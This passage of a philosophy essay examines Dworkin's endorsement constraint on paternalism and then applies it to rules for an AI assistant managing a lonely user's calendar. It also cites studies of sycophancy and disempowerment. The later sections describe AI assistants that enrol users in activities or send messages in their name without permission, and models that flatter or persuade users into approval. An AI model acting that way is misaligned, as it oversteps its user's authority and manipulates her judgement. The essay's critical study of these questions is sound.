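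Arneson argues against the strong version using the example of a poet called Samantha. She has written an excellent poem but denies that it adds anything to her life, because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks the poem makes her life better anyway, since refusing to endorse a good for such bad reasons shouldn't cancel its value. In a second case, Samantha loves someone who loves her in return, but as a Stoic she believes that attachments make a life worse. She gets plenty of contentment from other things. If endorsement is necessary, this love has no value for her.

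The love affair is a better example than the poem, because a defender of Dworkin can say that the poem is admirable without being good for Samantha, but few people would say this about mutual love. Still, the affair passes Fanciullo's engagement constraint, since Samantha loves the other person. The man's prayers fail it because he feels nothing positive about them. Dworkin's conclusion about forced prayer therefore doesn't need a constraint as strong as his. A weaker one would block less paternalism, though, since a government could force people into activities they enjoy but disapprove of.

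Arneson also objects to the challenge model itself. According to Metapsychology's review of *Dworkin and His Critics*, he accuses Dworkin of confusing an admirable life with a choice-worthy one. This seems a fair criticism of step 2. We judge performances by their motives and skill, but a woman who has health, love and interesting work through luck has a life well worth choosing, even if she met no challenge in getting them.

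### Manufactured endorsement

Dworkin accepts that later endorsement can sometimes redeem an intervention. A child whose parents force him to take piano lessons may later agree that the lessons made his life better. But Dworkin requires the intervention to be short and limited enough that the person loses little if he never endorses it. The endorsement must also be genuine, which it isn't if someone has hypnotised, brainwashed or frightened him into it. Dworkin thinks that threats of criminal punishment corrupt people's judgement, so even a convert's sincere endorsement can't show that the threats improved his life.

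The argument against paternalism fails unless endorsement must be genuine. Suppose a government uses threats to make a man pray, fear wears away his doubts, and after ten years he is devout and grateful. If his gratitude were enough to count as endorsement, the threats would have worked, and a government whose threats had failed would have a reason to try harsher ones.

*Liberalism and Paternalism* calls Dworkin's limits arbitrary. They would be if the only thing wrong with the convert's endorsement were that the intervention caused it, because the lessons caused the boy's endorsement too. He could hardly have learned to value playing the piano without playing it. The article also points out that people often hold their convictions unreflectively and that the law inevitably helps to shape those convictions. If an endorsement were genuine only when no outside pressure had influenced it, hardly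 anyone would genuinely endorse anything.

A better test is how the intervention led to the endorsement. In Lovett and Riedener's sense of "manifest", the boy's love of playing manifests what is good about playing, which the lessons put him in a position to notice, while the convert's devotion manifests his fear. We can also ask whether the same treatment would have made the person approve of something worthless. Ten years of threats might have made the convert just as devoted to counting grass, whereas ten years of compulsory grass-counting without threats would probably have left the boy bored.

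We could also ask whether people would still endorse a thing after learning how they came to endorse it. Someone who drops a belief on discovering that a hypnotist planted it would fail this test. But a convert would pass if he knew all about the threats and fear had destroyed his ability to doubt. Dworkin therefore needs his further condition that the method of changing people's minds must not weaken their ability to think critically about the change.

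Dworkin is too quick to dismiss every conversion that begins with a threat. Suppose the threat only gets the man into the chapel. He listens to the sermons, argues with the priest for years, and comes to believe for reasons he could explain. Fear explains why he first went but not why he believes, so his endorsement seems as genuine as the boy's. Dworkin can object that years of compulsory chapel are neither short nor limited, but that objection concerns what the man risked losing, and he has gained something.

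So critical paternalism doesn't always defeat itself. It does if it leaves people unpersuaded, or persuades them by a method that would have worked equally well for something worthless. A government that threatens a million people can't know in advance how many will have the kind of conversion that makes their lives better.

### Serious mistakes and changes of mind

T. M. Wilkinson argues that the endorsement constraint fails for certain important mistakes. Either it implies something nobody can believe, or Dworkin has to interpret it so narrowly that it no longer rules out as much paternalism as he wants.

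Suppose a diabetic woman refuses insulin because a healer has told her that herbs will cure her. If the endorsement constraint covers her refusal, then a doctor who gives her insulin does her no good, which is hard to believe. Dworkin can reply that she wants to live, so the treatment is volitional paternalism, and that the constraint protects only convictions about what is worth having. But many such convictions rest on factual beliefs. For example, a monk might pray all day because he thinks God hears him. If he is wrong, an atheist government could close his monastery and say that it was correcting a factual error, just as the doctor was.

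Dworkin might distinguish the two cases by what each person values. The woman values her health and is wrong about how to get it, whereas the monk's belief in God is part of what he values. This distinction works for these two cases, but it is harder to apply to someone who refuses a blood transfusion because she believes that accepting it would deprive her of eternal life. She has a religious conviction, and she may also be wrong about the means to something she wants.

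Wilkinson also thinks that no version of the constraint deals sensibly with people who change their minds. Suppose a woman enters a convent at twenty and spends fifteen years convinced that no other life would be better. She then loses her faith and considers the years wasted. We need to know when a person must endorse a thing for it to count:

- **At the time:** her convent years were good for her, but the boy's piano lessons were not good for him, whatever he thinks later.
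- **Afterwards:** the lessons were good for him, but her convent years were worthless, although she lived them with complete conviction.
- **At either time:** both were good, but a government could defend an intervention by predicting that people will be grateful for it.
- **At both times:** neither was good.

Dworkin's defenders could choose the first rule and add that the lessons were only a means. The playing that the man endorses at thirty is good for him then, and the lessons made it possible. This gives reasonable results for both people. On this rule, however, later endorsement only adds new benefits and never turns a past misery into one. Anyone who looks back on a resented relationship as a blessing is therefore wrong to think that it was good for them all along.

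Wilkinson also objects to Dworkin's main argument, which rests on the value of integrity. In Dworkin's sense, someone has ethical integrity if he lives out of the conviction that his life is appropriate and that no other life would plainly be a better response to his situation. Wilkinson denies that the value of integrity supports Dworkin's opposition to paternalism. One reason for doubt is that integrity is a match between convictions and life, and a government can produce that match by changing either, so the frightened convert ends up with as much integrity as any other believer.

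To explain what he lacks, Dworkin needs another good, which Clayton separates from the first. People should identify with their lives, and they should also work out for themselves what makes a life valuable. Dworkin calls this second task "the most important part of the challenge" that people face. The boy at the piano shows the difference, since he came to identify with an activity he didn't choose. But if the lessons can make a life better, then working out for oneself what is valuable can't be necessary for every benefit. A perfectionist can then ask how much of it is worth giving up for other goods.

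### Removing bad options

Dworkin's argument is most convincing when a government forces people into one particular way of life. Hurka considers a milder policy that forbids only the worst option. Suppose someone can choose among ten activities, and the tenth is positively bad. The government bans the tenth and leaves the person free to choose among the other nine. Even if the person endorsed the tenth and now does something worthless without endorsing it, this is an improvement, because a worthless activity is better than a bad one.

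Hurka extends the argument to activities that have no value either way. Endorsement can't add value to them, so a ban destroys nothing of value.

This is a serious problem for Dworkin because he also holds that an activity must have objective value to serve someone's critical interests. The icicle man endorses his winters, but if they have no such value, they do nothing for those interests. If the government bans them, he does something he doesn't endorse, which does nothing for his critical interests either. The ban therefore leaves him no worse off in this respect, and it may lead him to something good that he comes to endorse. So Dworkin's theory rules out forcing people into good lives, but it doesn't rule out preventing them from living worthless ones.

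Sládeček replies that the ban would deprive people of a pleasure and leave them resentful, and that a list of human goods without enjoyment would be cold. That is surely right about the icicle man. But anyone who gives this reply has to count pleasure in worthless things as a benefit, and strict joint-necessity theories don't. Dworkin could say that the ban harms the man's volitional interests, since the man wants his trucks. But Dworkin would then have to explain why these interests should outweigh the chance of a critically better life.

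Hurka uses homosexuality as his example of an option that people consider intrinsically bad. He notes that those who want to ban it don't think it is merely a second-best kind of relationship. Sládeček answers that this is the opinion of particular groups, often for religious reasons, and that Hurka gives no example of an activity that really is evil in the relevant way. If an activity harms other people, a government can ban it to protect them, without relying on paternalism. Sládeček's answer doesn't refute Hurka's logic, but the example is a good reason to distrust officials who think they have found an option that nobody should have.

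Dworkin has his own objection to narrowing people's choices, which is that a life is not a greater success when others have "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized" it in advance. If part of the challenge is to work out what is worth doing, then an official who quietly removes options has done some of that work for people. Their endorsement of what remains may also be worth less, as with the orphan brought up in a monastery. But nobody considers every possible life, and every culture has forgotten most of them. Someone who loses one option out of ten can still choose well among the other nine, so the strength of Dworkin's objection depends on how much others have removed.

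Another of Hurka's examples is a philosopher who knows he should spend the evening reading philosophy but can't resist the television. His wife forces or tricks him into reading. He may later be glad of it, and the reading may be better for him because he comes to endorse it. Sládeček says the philosopher might accept this from his wife, but not from police officers who came to his flat to switch off the television. People allow those close to them liberties they would never allow the state, and a state that governs by deceit loses its legitimacy.

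The contrast is convincing, but it is not about well-being, because an evening of philosophy may do the man as much good whoever turns off the television. Sládeček gives a reason to object to the police even if they benefit the man, which is a different objection from Dworkin's. The example is also a poor test of critical paternalism, because the man already believes that reading is better.

Arneson argues that the endorsement constraint permits coercion when people value an activity without making it one of their aims. A man who drinks beer on the couch may think more highly of strenuous achievements. If someone forced him off the couch, he would be doing something he values, and he might come to endorse it fully. Sládeček replies that valuing something more than leisure doesn't imply approving of an intervention to bring it about. Conversely, a woman may support public spending on Shakespeare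 while having no interest in seeing the plays. Whether people endorse a good is therefore a separate question from whether they endorse what others do to promote it.

### Preventing harm without endorsement

The endorsement constraint applies only to what can make a life better by being part of it, not to what makes a life worse. Savita's constant hunger is bad for her even though she approves of the arrangement that causes it. Someone who makes sure she gets enough to eat prevents a harm, and this helps her even if she doesn't see being free from hunger as an achievement or as part of a good life.

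Dworkin overlooks this possibility when he moves from step 6 to step 7. Even if what people do under threat adds no value to their lives, the threat may prevent something that would have made their lives worse. To rule this out, he would need a matching constraint on harm, under which nothing makes a person's life worse unless they object to it. That constraint is much less plausible, because people who have learned to expect little may not object to treatment that harms them.

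He could reply that Savita wants not to be hungry, so feeding her is volitional paternalism. This may be true of hunger and pain, which almost everyone wants to avoid. But the endorsement argument then does not apply to a great deal of paternalism, including much of what governments do about drugs, dangerous work and unsafe products.

Arneson imagines Tom, a young man who decides to kill himself over a trivial disappointment. Tom is not ill or deceived, and he knows that he would soon get over it and live a normal life. Stopping him would benefit him even if he never endorsed being stopped, because he would go on to have years containing many things that he does endorse, and those would be good for him even on Dworkin's theory. So if it is wrong to stop Tom, the reason can't be that he would gain nothing.

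### When paternalism succeeds

Arneson asks whether paternalism is still wrong if it "actually succeeds in making the person better off". He defended a qualified but absolute ban on paternalism in 1980 and later changed his mind. A claim about what benefits people doesn't settle what others may do to them. If Dworkin is right about endorsement, forced prayer does a man no good, but that is an odd explanation of why it is wrong to threaten him with prison. Even if Dworkin is mistaken and Samantha's unendorsed poem is good for her, it doesn't follow that anyone would have been justified in locking her in a room until she wrote it.

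The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg bases his opposition to paternalism on a person's right to decide. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) quotes Feinberg's view that a reckless person's life belongs to him, so he must be the one to decide what happens to it "for better or worse". Feinberg allows others to interfere with choices that aren't voluntary enough, but not with fully voluntary ones.

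Respecting a person's will in this way does several things that a theory of well-being can't. It protects choices that really are bad for the person. It also protects trivial choices, so the icicle man can keep his trucks without proving that icicles matter or that he has reflected on them. It lets a person permit interference, as the philosopher does if he asks his wife to hide the remote control. And it gives a person a complaint if someone overrides his will without permission, even if he ends up better off. For example, a man can be glad he learned the piano and still think nobody should have threatened him into it.

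Arneson tries to account for some of this by treating autonomy as a good on an objective list. Interference then involves a loss of well-being, which will sometimes exceed the gain. He also warns that laws cannot be closely fitted to individual cases and that policies aimed at people who choose badly may stigmatise them. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects that he defines autonomy as pursuing goals adopted after reflective scrutiny, which seems to bring back the endorsement requirement he had rejected. Arneson can answer that autonomy is one good among many and that the value of the others doesn't depend on it. But it follows that a large enough gain to a person always justifies overriding their will, whereas Feinberg thinks that such a gain is never enough.

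The same article proposes that an objective good benefits a person only if they would not rationally reject it after reflection. This handles the poem well, because Samantha's silly theory of art would probably not survive much thought. But as a limit on paternalism, it has the same gap as Dworkin's constraint, because it doesn't settle whether anyone may force a good on a man who refuses it but would accept it on reflection.

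Dworkin's later work relies less on what benefits people. McClain and Fleming (2015), in *Dworkin's Perfectionism*, explain that his book *Justice for Hedgehogs* starts from two principles of dignity, that people must take their own lives seriously and that each person has a special responsibility for deciding what counts as success in their own life. They read his argument for rights as limiting the grounds on which governments may act, and note that he denied deriving rights from people's most important interests. A government may encourage people to use their freedom responsibly, but it may not make the final decision for them. On this view, the man can object to compulsory prayer without first settling whether it would benefit him.

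*Does Dignity Help in Thinking about Paternalism?* argues that Dworkin's idea of dignity is too undeveloped to show when one adult's paternalism towards another is wrong all things considered. The idea does somewhat better at explaining why some kinds of paternalism are wrong unless something outweighs the objection, and that may be as much as we should expect from it. Arneson points out that a seat-belt law and a theocracy both override people's wills, though to very different degrees, and that an absolute right against this would forbid both. It would also forbid anyone to stop Tom. A less absolute form of respect could let a friend restrain Tom for a night, when he stands to lose everything over a disappointment he will soon forget, without letting the friend choose Tom's career.

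Arneson also complains that opposition to paternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers". People who plan well lose little when the state leaves them alone, while people who plan badly are often worse off to begin with and might gain a lot from restrictions. This is a strong argument against treating non-interference as all we owe each other, but a weaker one for coercion, because bad choosers can also benefit from advice, money and a chance to change their minds, all of which they are free to refuse.

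## Rules for an AI system that needs its user's endorsement

An AI assistant with access to its user's calendar can do more than give advice, which the user could refuse. Suppose Ines has moved to a new city and tells her assistant that she is lonely, especially on Tuesday evenings. The assistant can change her calendar and send messages in her name. A choir near her flat rehearses on Tuesdays, and the assistant predicts that joining would be good for her, mainly because she would make friends. But Ines once went to a rehearsal, and she says that choirs don't appeal to her.

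The assistant could stay silent about the choir. It could offer the choir as one option when she asks how to meet people, or suggest it unprompted. It could nudge her by making it easier to go than not to go, for example by keeping her Tuesdays free and reminding her when rehearsals start. Or it could sign her up. Its designers might choose any of six rules:

| Rule | Information the assistant needs | What it does about the choir |
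|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asks | Her request and what she means by it | Stays silent, or offers the choir if she asks how to meet people |
| Promote listed goods | A list of goods, their weights, and a forecast of what the choir would add | Nudges her, or signs her up if the forecast is good enough |
| Act only on goods endorsed beforehand | A dated record of what she has endorsed | Suggests the choir only if the record covers it |
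| Act, then check | Her opinion some weeks later, and how she came to hold it | Signs her up for a trial, then asks if she is glad |
| Act on what she would endorse on reflection | A forecast of what she would think if informed and calm | Nudges her if the forecast is favourable |
| Require a listed good and endorsement | The list and her own attitude | Leaves the choir alone and suggests something else |

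### Requests and lists

The rule that an assistant should do what its user asks requires the least information and leaves the user in control. Even people who want AI to promote well-being accept this rule for most work. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models should have a mode designed for long-term well-being, but they think satisfying immediate preferences is a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising.

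The rule fails when a request does the person no good. Suppose Ines talks to the assistant until midnight every Tuesday, and it continues because she keeps asking. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. One comforting answer is harmless, but several weeks of them can delay an honest look at the relationship, and no test of a single reply would detect this. They partly blame a common training method in which people choose the reply they prefer from a pair, which rewards replies that please immediately.

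People may also disapprove of their own requests. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) searched 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people for times when they treated AI as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. The participants were often unaware that they did this, and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. The sample is small, but the study illustrates how a request can be good evidence of what someone wants but not of what she endorses.

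An assistant that promotes listed goods has the opposite fault. Its designers list goods such as friendship, health and knowledge, and it picks whichever action it predicts will add most to them. It treats Ines's dislike of choirs only as a sign that she might drop out. If it still predicts a benefit, it nudges her or signs her up. Anyone who thought the chemistry student gained nothing from her unwanted knowledge will object to this. The prediction may also be wrong about Ines even if it is right about most lonely people, because the assistant sees only a small part of her life.

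### Asking first

The assistant could instead ask Ines at the start what matters to her, and promote only those things. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) defend a similar approach in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Several of them work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, but write in a personal capacity. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients benefit from expert judgement but keep the final choice, and call this relationship "scaffolded autonomy".

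Laukkonen and colleagues also distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. They suggest that an assistant could use its memory to give a user's long-term projects priority over her impulsive requests, and they would also let people choose a system that just follows instructions.

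The more generally Ines describes her goals, the more this rule permits. If she said that she wanted more company, the assistant might treat her as having endorsed a choir, since a choir would provide company, but it could not do so if she said that she wanted to see more of her sister. As with paternalist laws, a vague enough goal would authorise almost anything. Designers can limit this by letting specific statements override general ones. Her remark about choirs would then rule out the choir, and the assistant would suggest a supper club instead. But endorsements also go out of date, and people cannot endorse a good in advance if they have never heard of it.

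Designers could deal with these problems by having the assistant ask about each new thing, but frequent questions are a burden. A simple rule is to ask only if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the user will say yes and benefit, *b* is the size of the benefit, and *c* is the burden of the interruption. Suppose the choir would benefit Ines by 20 units if she came to like it, and the burden of a question is 1 unit. Before she has mentioned choirs, the chance might be 10%, so the expected benefit of asking is 2 units and the assistant should ask. Once she has said that choirs don't appeal to her, the chance might fall to 2%, so the expected benefit of asking again is only 0.4 units and the assistant should not ask. It could ask again if she mentions that she misses singing with her grandmother.

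Asking for a user's endorsement also causes more problems the more often the system does it. Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, in which people resist because they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. Someone who has to approve forty things a day will probably stop reading them, and her approval will then mean very little.

Anderson and colleagues propose instead that every provider offer at least one opt-in well-being mode in which the user chooses among three roles for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges her. When the assistant disagrees with her, it should briefly explain why, referring to her stated goals or the evidence. She can overrule it or change its role at any time.

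If Ines chose a coach, it could ask whether she is dismissing all choirs because of one dull evening, whereas a concierge would not. By choosing the coach, she agrees to have her decisions questioned, but she doesn't endorse choirs or anything else it might recommend. The proposal is therefore more modest than a rule that lets the assistant act on her general goals, and I think that makes it better. Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people. "Coach" is an example of such a label, since it flatters software that argues with its user.

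### Asking afterwards

People are often wrong about what they will like, so an assistant that acts first and asks later might find goods that Ines would never have endorsed in advance. For example, it could sign her up for an activity for three weeks, ask whether she is glad, and cancel if she isn't.

One objection is that the user never gave the assistant permission to enrol her in the choir. It has sent a message in her name and used up three of her evenings, which it can't give back. Even if her approval in week three shows that the choir was good for her, it doesn't show that the assistant was entitled to enrol her.

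A user's approval of the choir she joined may not show that it was good for her. She may have discovered that she likes singing, or grown fond of the people she walks home with. But if the assistant has spent three weeks telling her how much happier she sounds, her approval may be evidence only of how persuasive the assistant is. Dworkin's argument against paternalism faced the same problem with a government that frightens people into gratitude, but an assistant can win approval pleasantly, in private, and with detailed knowledge of the person.

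Training could make this worse. Anderson and colleagues want providers to follow up with willing users days or weeks after a conversation, and eventually to train models to prefer conversations that lead to less regret or greater clarity. This would correct the bias towards pleasing people immediately. However, a model can reduce Ines's regret either by helping her choose well or by convincing her that she chose well, and developers can't tell which happened by asking her whether she regrets her choice. Anderson and colleagues say that training should set explicit limits on manipulation, but these would help only if developers can detect it when it happens.

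There is some evidence that AI advice can change what people do without improving their understanding. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) ran a randomised trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended cutting back on spending. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. This is evidence about behaviour rather than endorsement, and people can sensibly follow advice they don't fully understand, as patients often do. But someone who changes her behaviour after talking to an AI system may not have learned much about why the change is good.

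Developers can test for manufactured endorsement more easily than anyone could test Dworkin's government. They could recruit volunteers to try a new weekly activity and have the assistant promote choirs to half and counting grass to the other half, with equal enthusiasm. If both groups were equally glad three weeks later, their approval would be no evidence that choirs are worthwhile. If the singers were much more positive, the choir itself was probably part of the reason. The test would show how far to trust such approval in general, but not whether the assistant had talked Ines in particular into being glad.

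### Guessing what she would endorse

Instead of asking Ines, the assistant could predict what she would endorse if she were calm and well informed and had time to think. This turns Railton's appeal to idealised attitudes into a procedure for software. Laukkonen and colleagues discuss a much larger-scale precursor, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), in which a superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Unlike Yudkowsky, they do not assume the process would reach a coherent answer.

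The assistant might nudge Ines to join because it predicts that, on reflection, she would put her coldness down to shyness and decide to join. But nobody can observe what Ines would decide on reflection. If the model has learned from the advice people usually give to lonely newcomers, it may predict that nearly everyone would decide to join something. The designers will then have a list of goods, but they will describe it as the user's own considered opinion. If Ines keeps refusing, they can always claim that she hasn't reflected enough.

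Designers can check for a hidden list by counting how many users the model predicts would reject a listed good on reflection. If almost none would, the appeal to reflection adds nothing to the list. Designers can also ask some users to think a decision through properly, then compare their conclusions with the model's earlier predictions.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, applies a reflective test only to people's reliance on Claude. Askell and colleagues write that "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while encouraging her to have other sources of support. So Claude might talk to Ines and also ask who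 else she could see. The test would not allow Claude to enrol her in a choir, and Askell and colleagues separately tell Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives and not to assume too much about what they want.

The test still depends partly on a list. Askell and colleagues want Claude to draw on accumulated human wisdom to support people's long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. By their account of that wisdom, flattery and isolation are corrosive, while honesty, real connection and personal growth are signs of care. These values, which few people would object to, will probably influence Claude's guess about whether Ines would endorse talking to it until midnight.

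OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values while remaining faithful to what people intend. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that limits the use of predictions. In the passage's example, "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". The model can point this out and help the user think, but it should not treat a forecast of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

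Under this approach, a prediction about what Ines would endorse on reflection can justify suggesting a choir to her but not signing her up. That avoids the worst consequence of a hidden list, because Ines can reject the prediction. The designers' values can still affect which considerations the assistant raises, since it could equally well mention that she might regret giving up her only free evening. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the revised document also explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences, so her earlier remark about choirs should presumably count. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The angry email is easy because most people would be grateful for the warning. Ines's case is harder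 because she might be grateful for the suggestion, or she might be tired of everyone telling her to join a choir.

### Requiring both

An assistant that follows a hybrid theory promotes something only if it provides a good on the theory's list and the user endorses it. The choir would offer Ines friendship, which is on the list, but it doesn't appeal to her, so the assistant looks for something that meets both conditions. If she has said that she loved playing football at university, it could suggest a local team that trains on Tuesdays.

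Applied to everything the assistant does, this rule would be absurd. If Ines asked it to book a bowling lane and bowling wasn't on the list, it would have to refuse. The rule makes sense only for things the assistant does on its own initiative. Combined with the rule about doing what she asks, it gives the following policy:

- **She asks for something:** the assistant does it, within limits on serious harm, and may mention a doubt once.
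- **A listed good that she endorses:** it suggests ways to pursue the good, and acts on them only if she has authorised it to.
- **A listed good whose appeal to her is unknown:** it asks once, if the likely benefit is greater than the cost of the question.
- **A listed good that she has rejected:** it stays silent unless she raises the subject or something relevant changes.
- **Something she endorses that isn't on the list:** it helps when she asks but doesn't promote it.

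Warnings need a separate rule. If Ines started talking about suicide, the assistant should offer help even if she doesn't endorse it, because the case for requiring endorsement is about what makes a life better, not about preventing serious harm.

Some people will find the policy too timid. Hawkins holds that something can be a good choice for a person even if it doesn't attract them yet, so the choir may be best for Ines after all, and an assistant that drops the subject could leave her lonely. A close friend might keep pressing her, but the friend knows her better, bears some of the consequences if she takes offence, and isn't also advising millions of other people. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI system may resist a person's short-term preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define that flourishing.

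Each of the two checks limits the damage when the other fails. If the list is wrong, Ines can refuse what the assistant promotes. If the assistant is good at winning her approval, it can use that skill only to promote things on the list. This protection is much weaker if the same company writes the list and builds the assistant. For example, the company might count conversation with its assistant as companionship. The assistant could then encourage Ines to spend her Tuesdays talking to it, and she might sincerely say she is glad.

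### Whether companies should write the list

Critics can reasonably object to giving AI companies this role at all. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives one version of the objection. The company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It says that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about society, but a company that decides what is good for Ines takes on a similar role in her private life.

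Laukkonen and colleagues make a stronger claim, even though they want AI to promote flourishing. They argue that any central attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism", because knowledge of what is good for people is local and depends on trade-offs that they make for themselves. "Inevitably" is too strong, since a health service can encourage exercise without becoming authoritarian. But scale does matter, because a company's mistake about what is good for people could steer millions of them in the same direction, while a friend's mistake misleads one person.

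Companies also have a financial interest in deciding that Ines needs more conversation rather than a choir, which is a good reason not to let them decide unsupervised. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets reward continued interaction, even when people would be better off with less.

Defenders of a list can reply that no assistant is neutral. One trained to produce replies that people prefer will promote whatever pleases them, although nobody listed this as a good. Laukkonen and colleagues add that ordinary safety rules already contain moral judgements. For example, a model may refuse to help build a bomb but agree to help make a factory farm more efficient. This is a good argument for publishing the values that a system already promotes, but it is less effective against a critic who wants assistants to carry out requests and never raise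 the user's own good unprompted. That critic accepts a less helpful assistant so that companies have less influence, which is a sensible choice for many people and one that an opt-in mode lets them make.

Publishing a list helps only if people can understand it. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany thinks that if Anthropic considers its constitution inaccessible to users and the public, it should have produced a version that suits them better. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law, which would give the terms a public meaning that the company did not invent. This could help settle what an assistant must never do to Ines, but human rights law gives little guidance on how she should spend her time.

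Laukkonen and colleagues would let other organisations write the lists. Communities, charities and firms could each offer a package of values that runs on top of a general model, and users would choose among the packages. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. This would reduce the power of AI companies and let people leave a package they dislike. But choosing a package is a very general kind of endorsement. If Ines picked one from a charity for lonely people, she would have agreed to hear its suggestions but would still need to be able to turn down the choir.

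## What people endorse at the time, afterwards and on reflection

Most of the rules that designers might give Ines's assistant depend on her approval, but they differ on when her approval counts. Suppose she does join the choir. She might enjoy the first rehearsal, regret three weeks later that it takes up her Tuesdays, and then decide after some thought that the friends she has made are worth it. Only the last is an endorsement in the full sense. Researchers have studied similar gaps in how people judge news articles, social media and AI advice, but have measured immediate approval far more often than considered judgement.

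### Clicks and considered preferences

In an early study of news recommendations, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models to predict both preferences. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles, and each then received one of ten others. One group got the article the models predicted they would "actually" most want to read, another got the one they would "ideally" most want to read, and a control group got one at random. The main comparison covers 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed.

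More people clicked to read the "actual" articles (52%) than the "ideal" ones (40%). Everyone then had to read their article, whatever they had chosen. People enjoyed the actual articles more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale), but those who read the ideal articles felt more strongly that reading had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay more for the service.

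The "ideal" question measures something close to endorsement in advance, while the later ratings record approval within minutes of reading, and nobody asked the participants again a week later. The benefit was also modest, since even the ideal articles scored just below the midpoint of the scale for making people better off. Some people may also have given answers that sounded respectable. The ideal algorithm was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a story about a paternity scandal, and few people like to admit that such a story is a better use of their time. However, Khambatta and colleagues found that personalised predictions beat a non-personalised approach, so the algorithm probably did more than apply one list of respectable topics to everyone.

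In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for the same gap on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting what the user would engage with. The researchers asked users about every tweet, and whether they wanted to see others like it.

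Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. People can therefore spend longer with a feed whose political content they would rather not have. The survey question measured a brief considered judgement that users made outside their normal scrolling, but it didn't measure how they felt afterwards about their time on Twitter.

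Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets that users said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, so a larger pool might give a better result. Someone who thinks it is good for people to understand their opponents could reasonably say that users had approved a feed that was worse for them in that respect.

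Clicks, like survey answers, can involve some thought. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, a 2024 study of how users adapt their behaviour to recommendation algorithms, argues that what people click on depends partly on their beliefs about the algorithm and on whether they are thinking ahead. A man might skip a video he would enjoy because he doesn't want the algorithm to recommend similar ones for a month.

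### Rating advice from AI

People's ratings of AI replies have more influence than a survey about tweets, because developers use such ratings in training. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, AI models' tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

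After eight turns of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people who had not, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would come back. Across the three experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

These ratings record approval at the time. Cheng and colleagues did not ask months later whether anyone wished they had apologised. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. To conclude that the flattered participants were worse off, we have to assume that their relationships were worth repairing. That is probably true of most friendships, but some people are better off not apologising if it would lead them back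 to a bully.

Anthropic has compared users' immediate approval with signs of later regret in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They counted a conversation as having "disempowerment potential" if it could distort the user's beliefs, if the user handed moral judgements over to the AI, or if the AI largely took over actions that express the user's values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some type.

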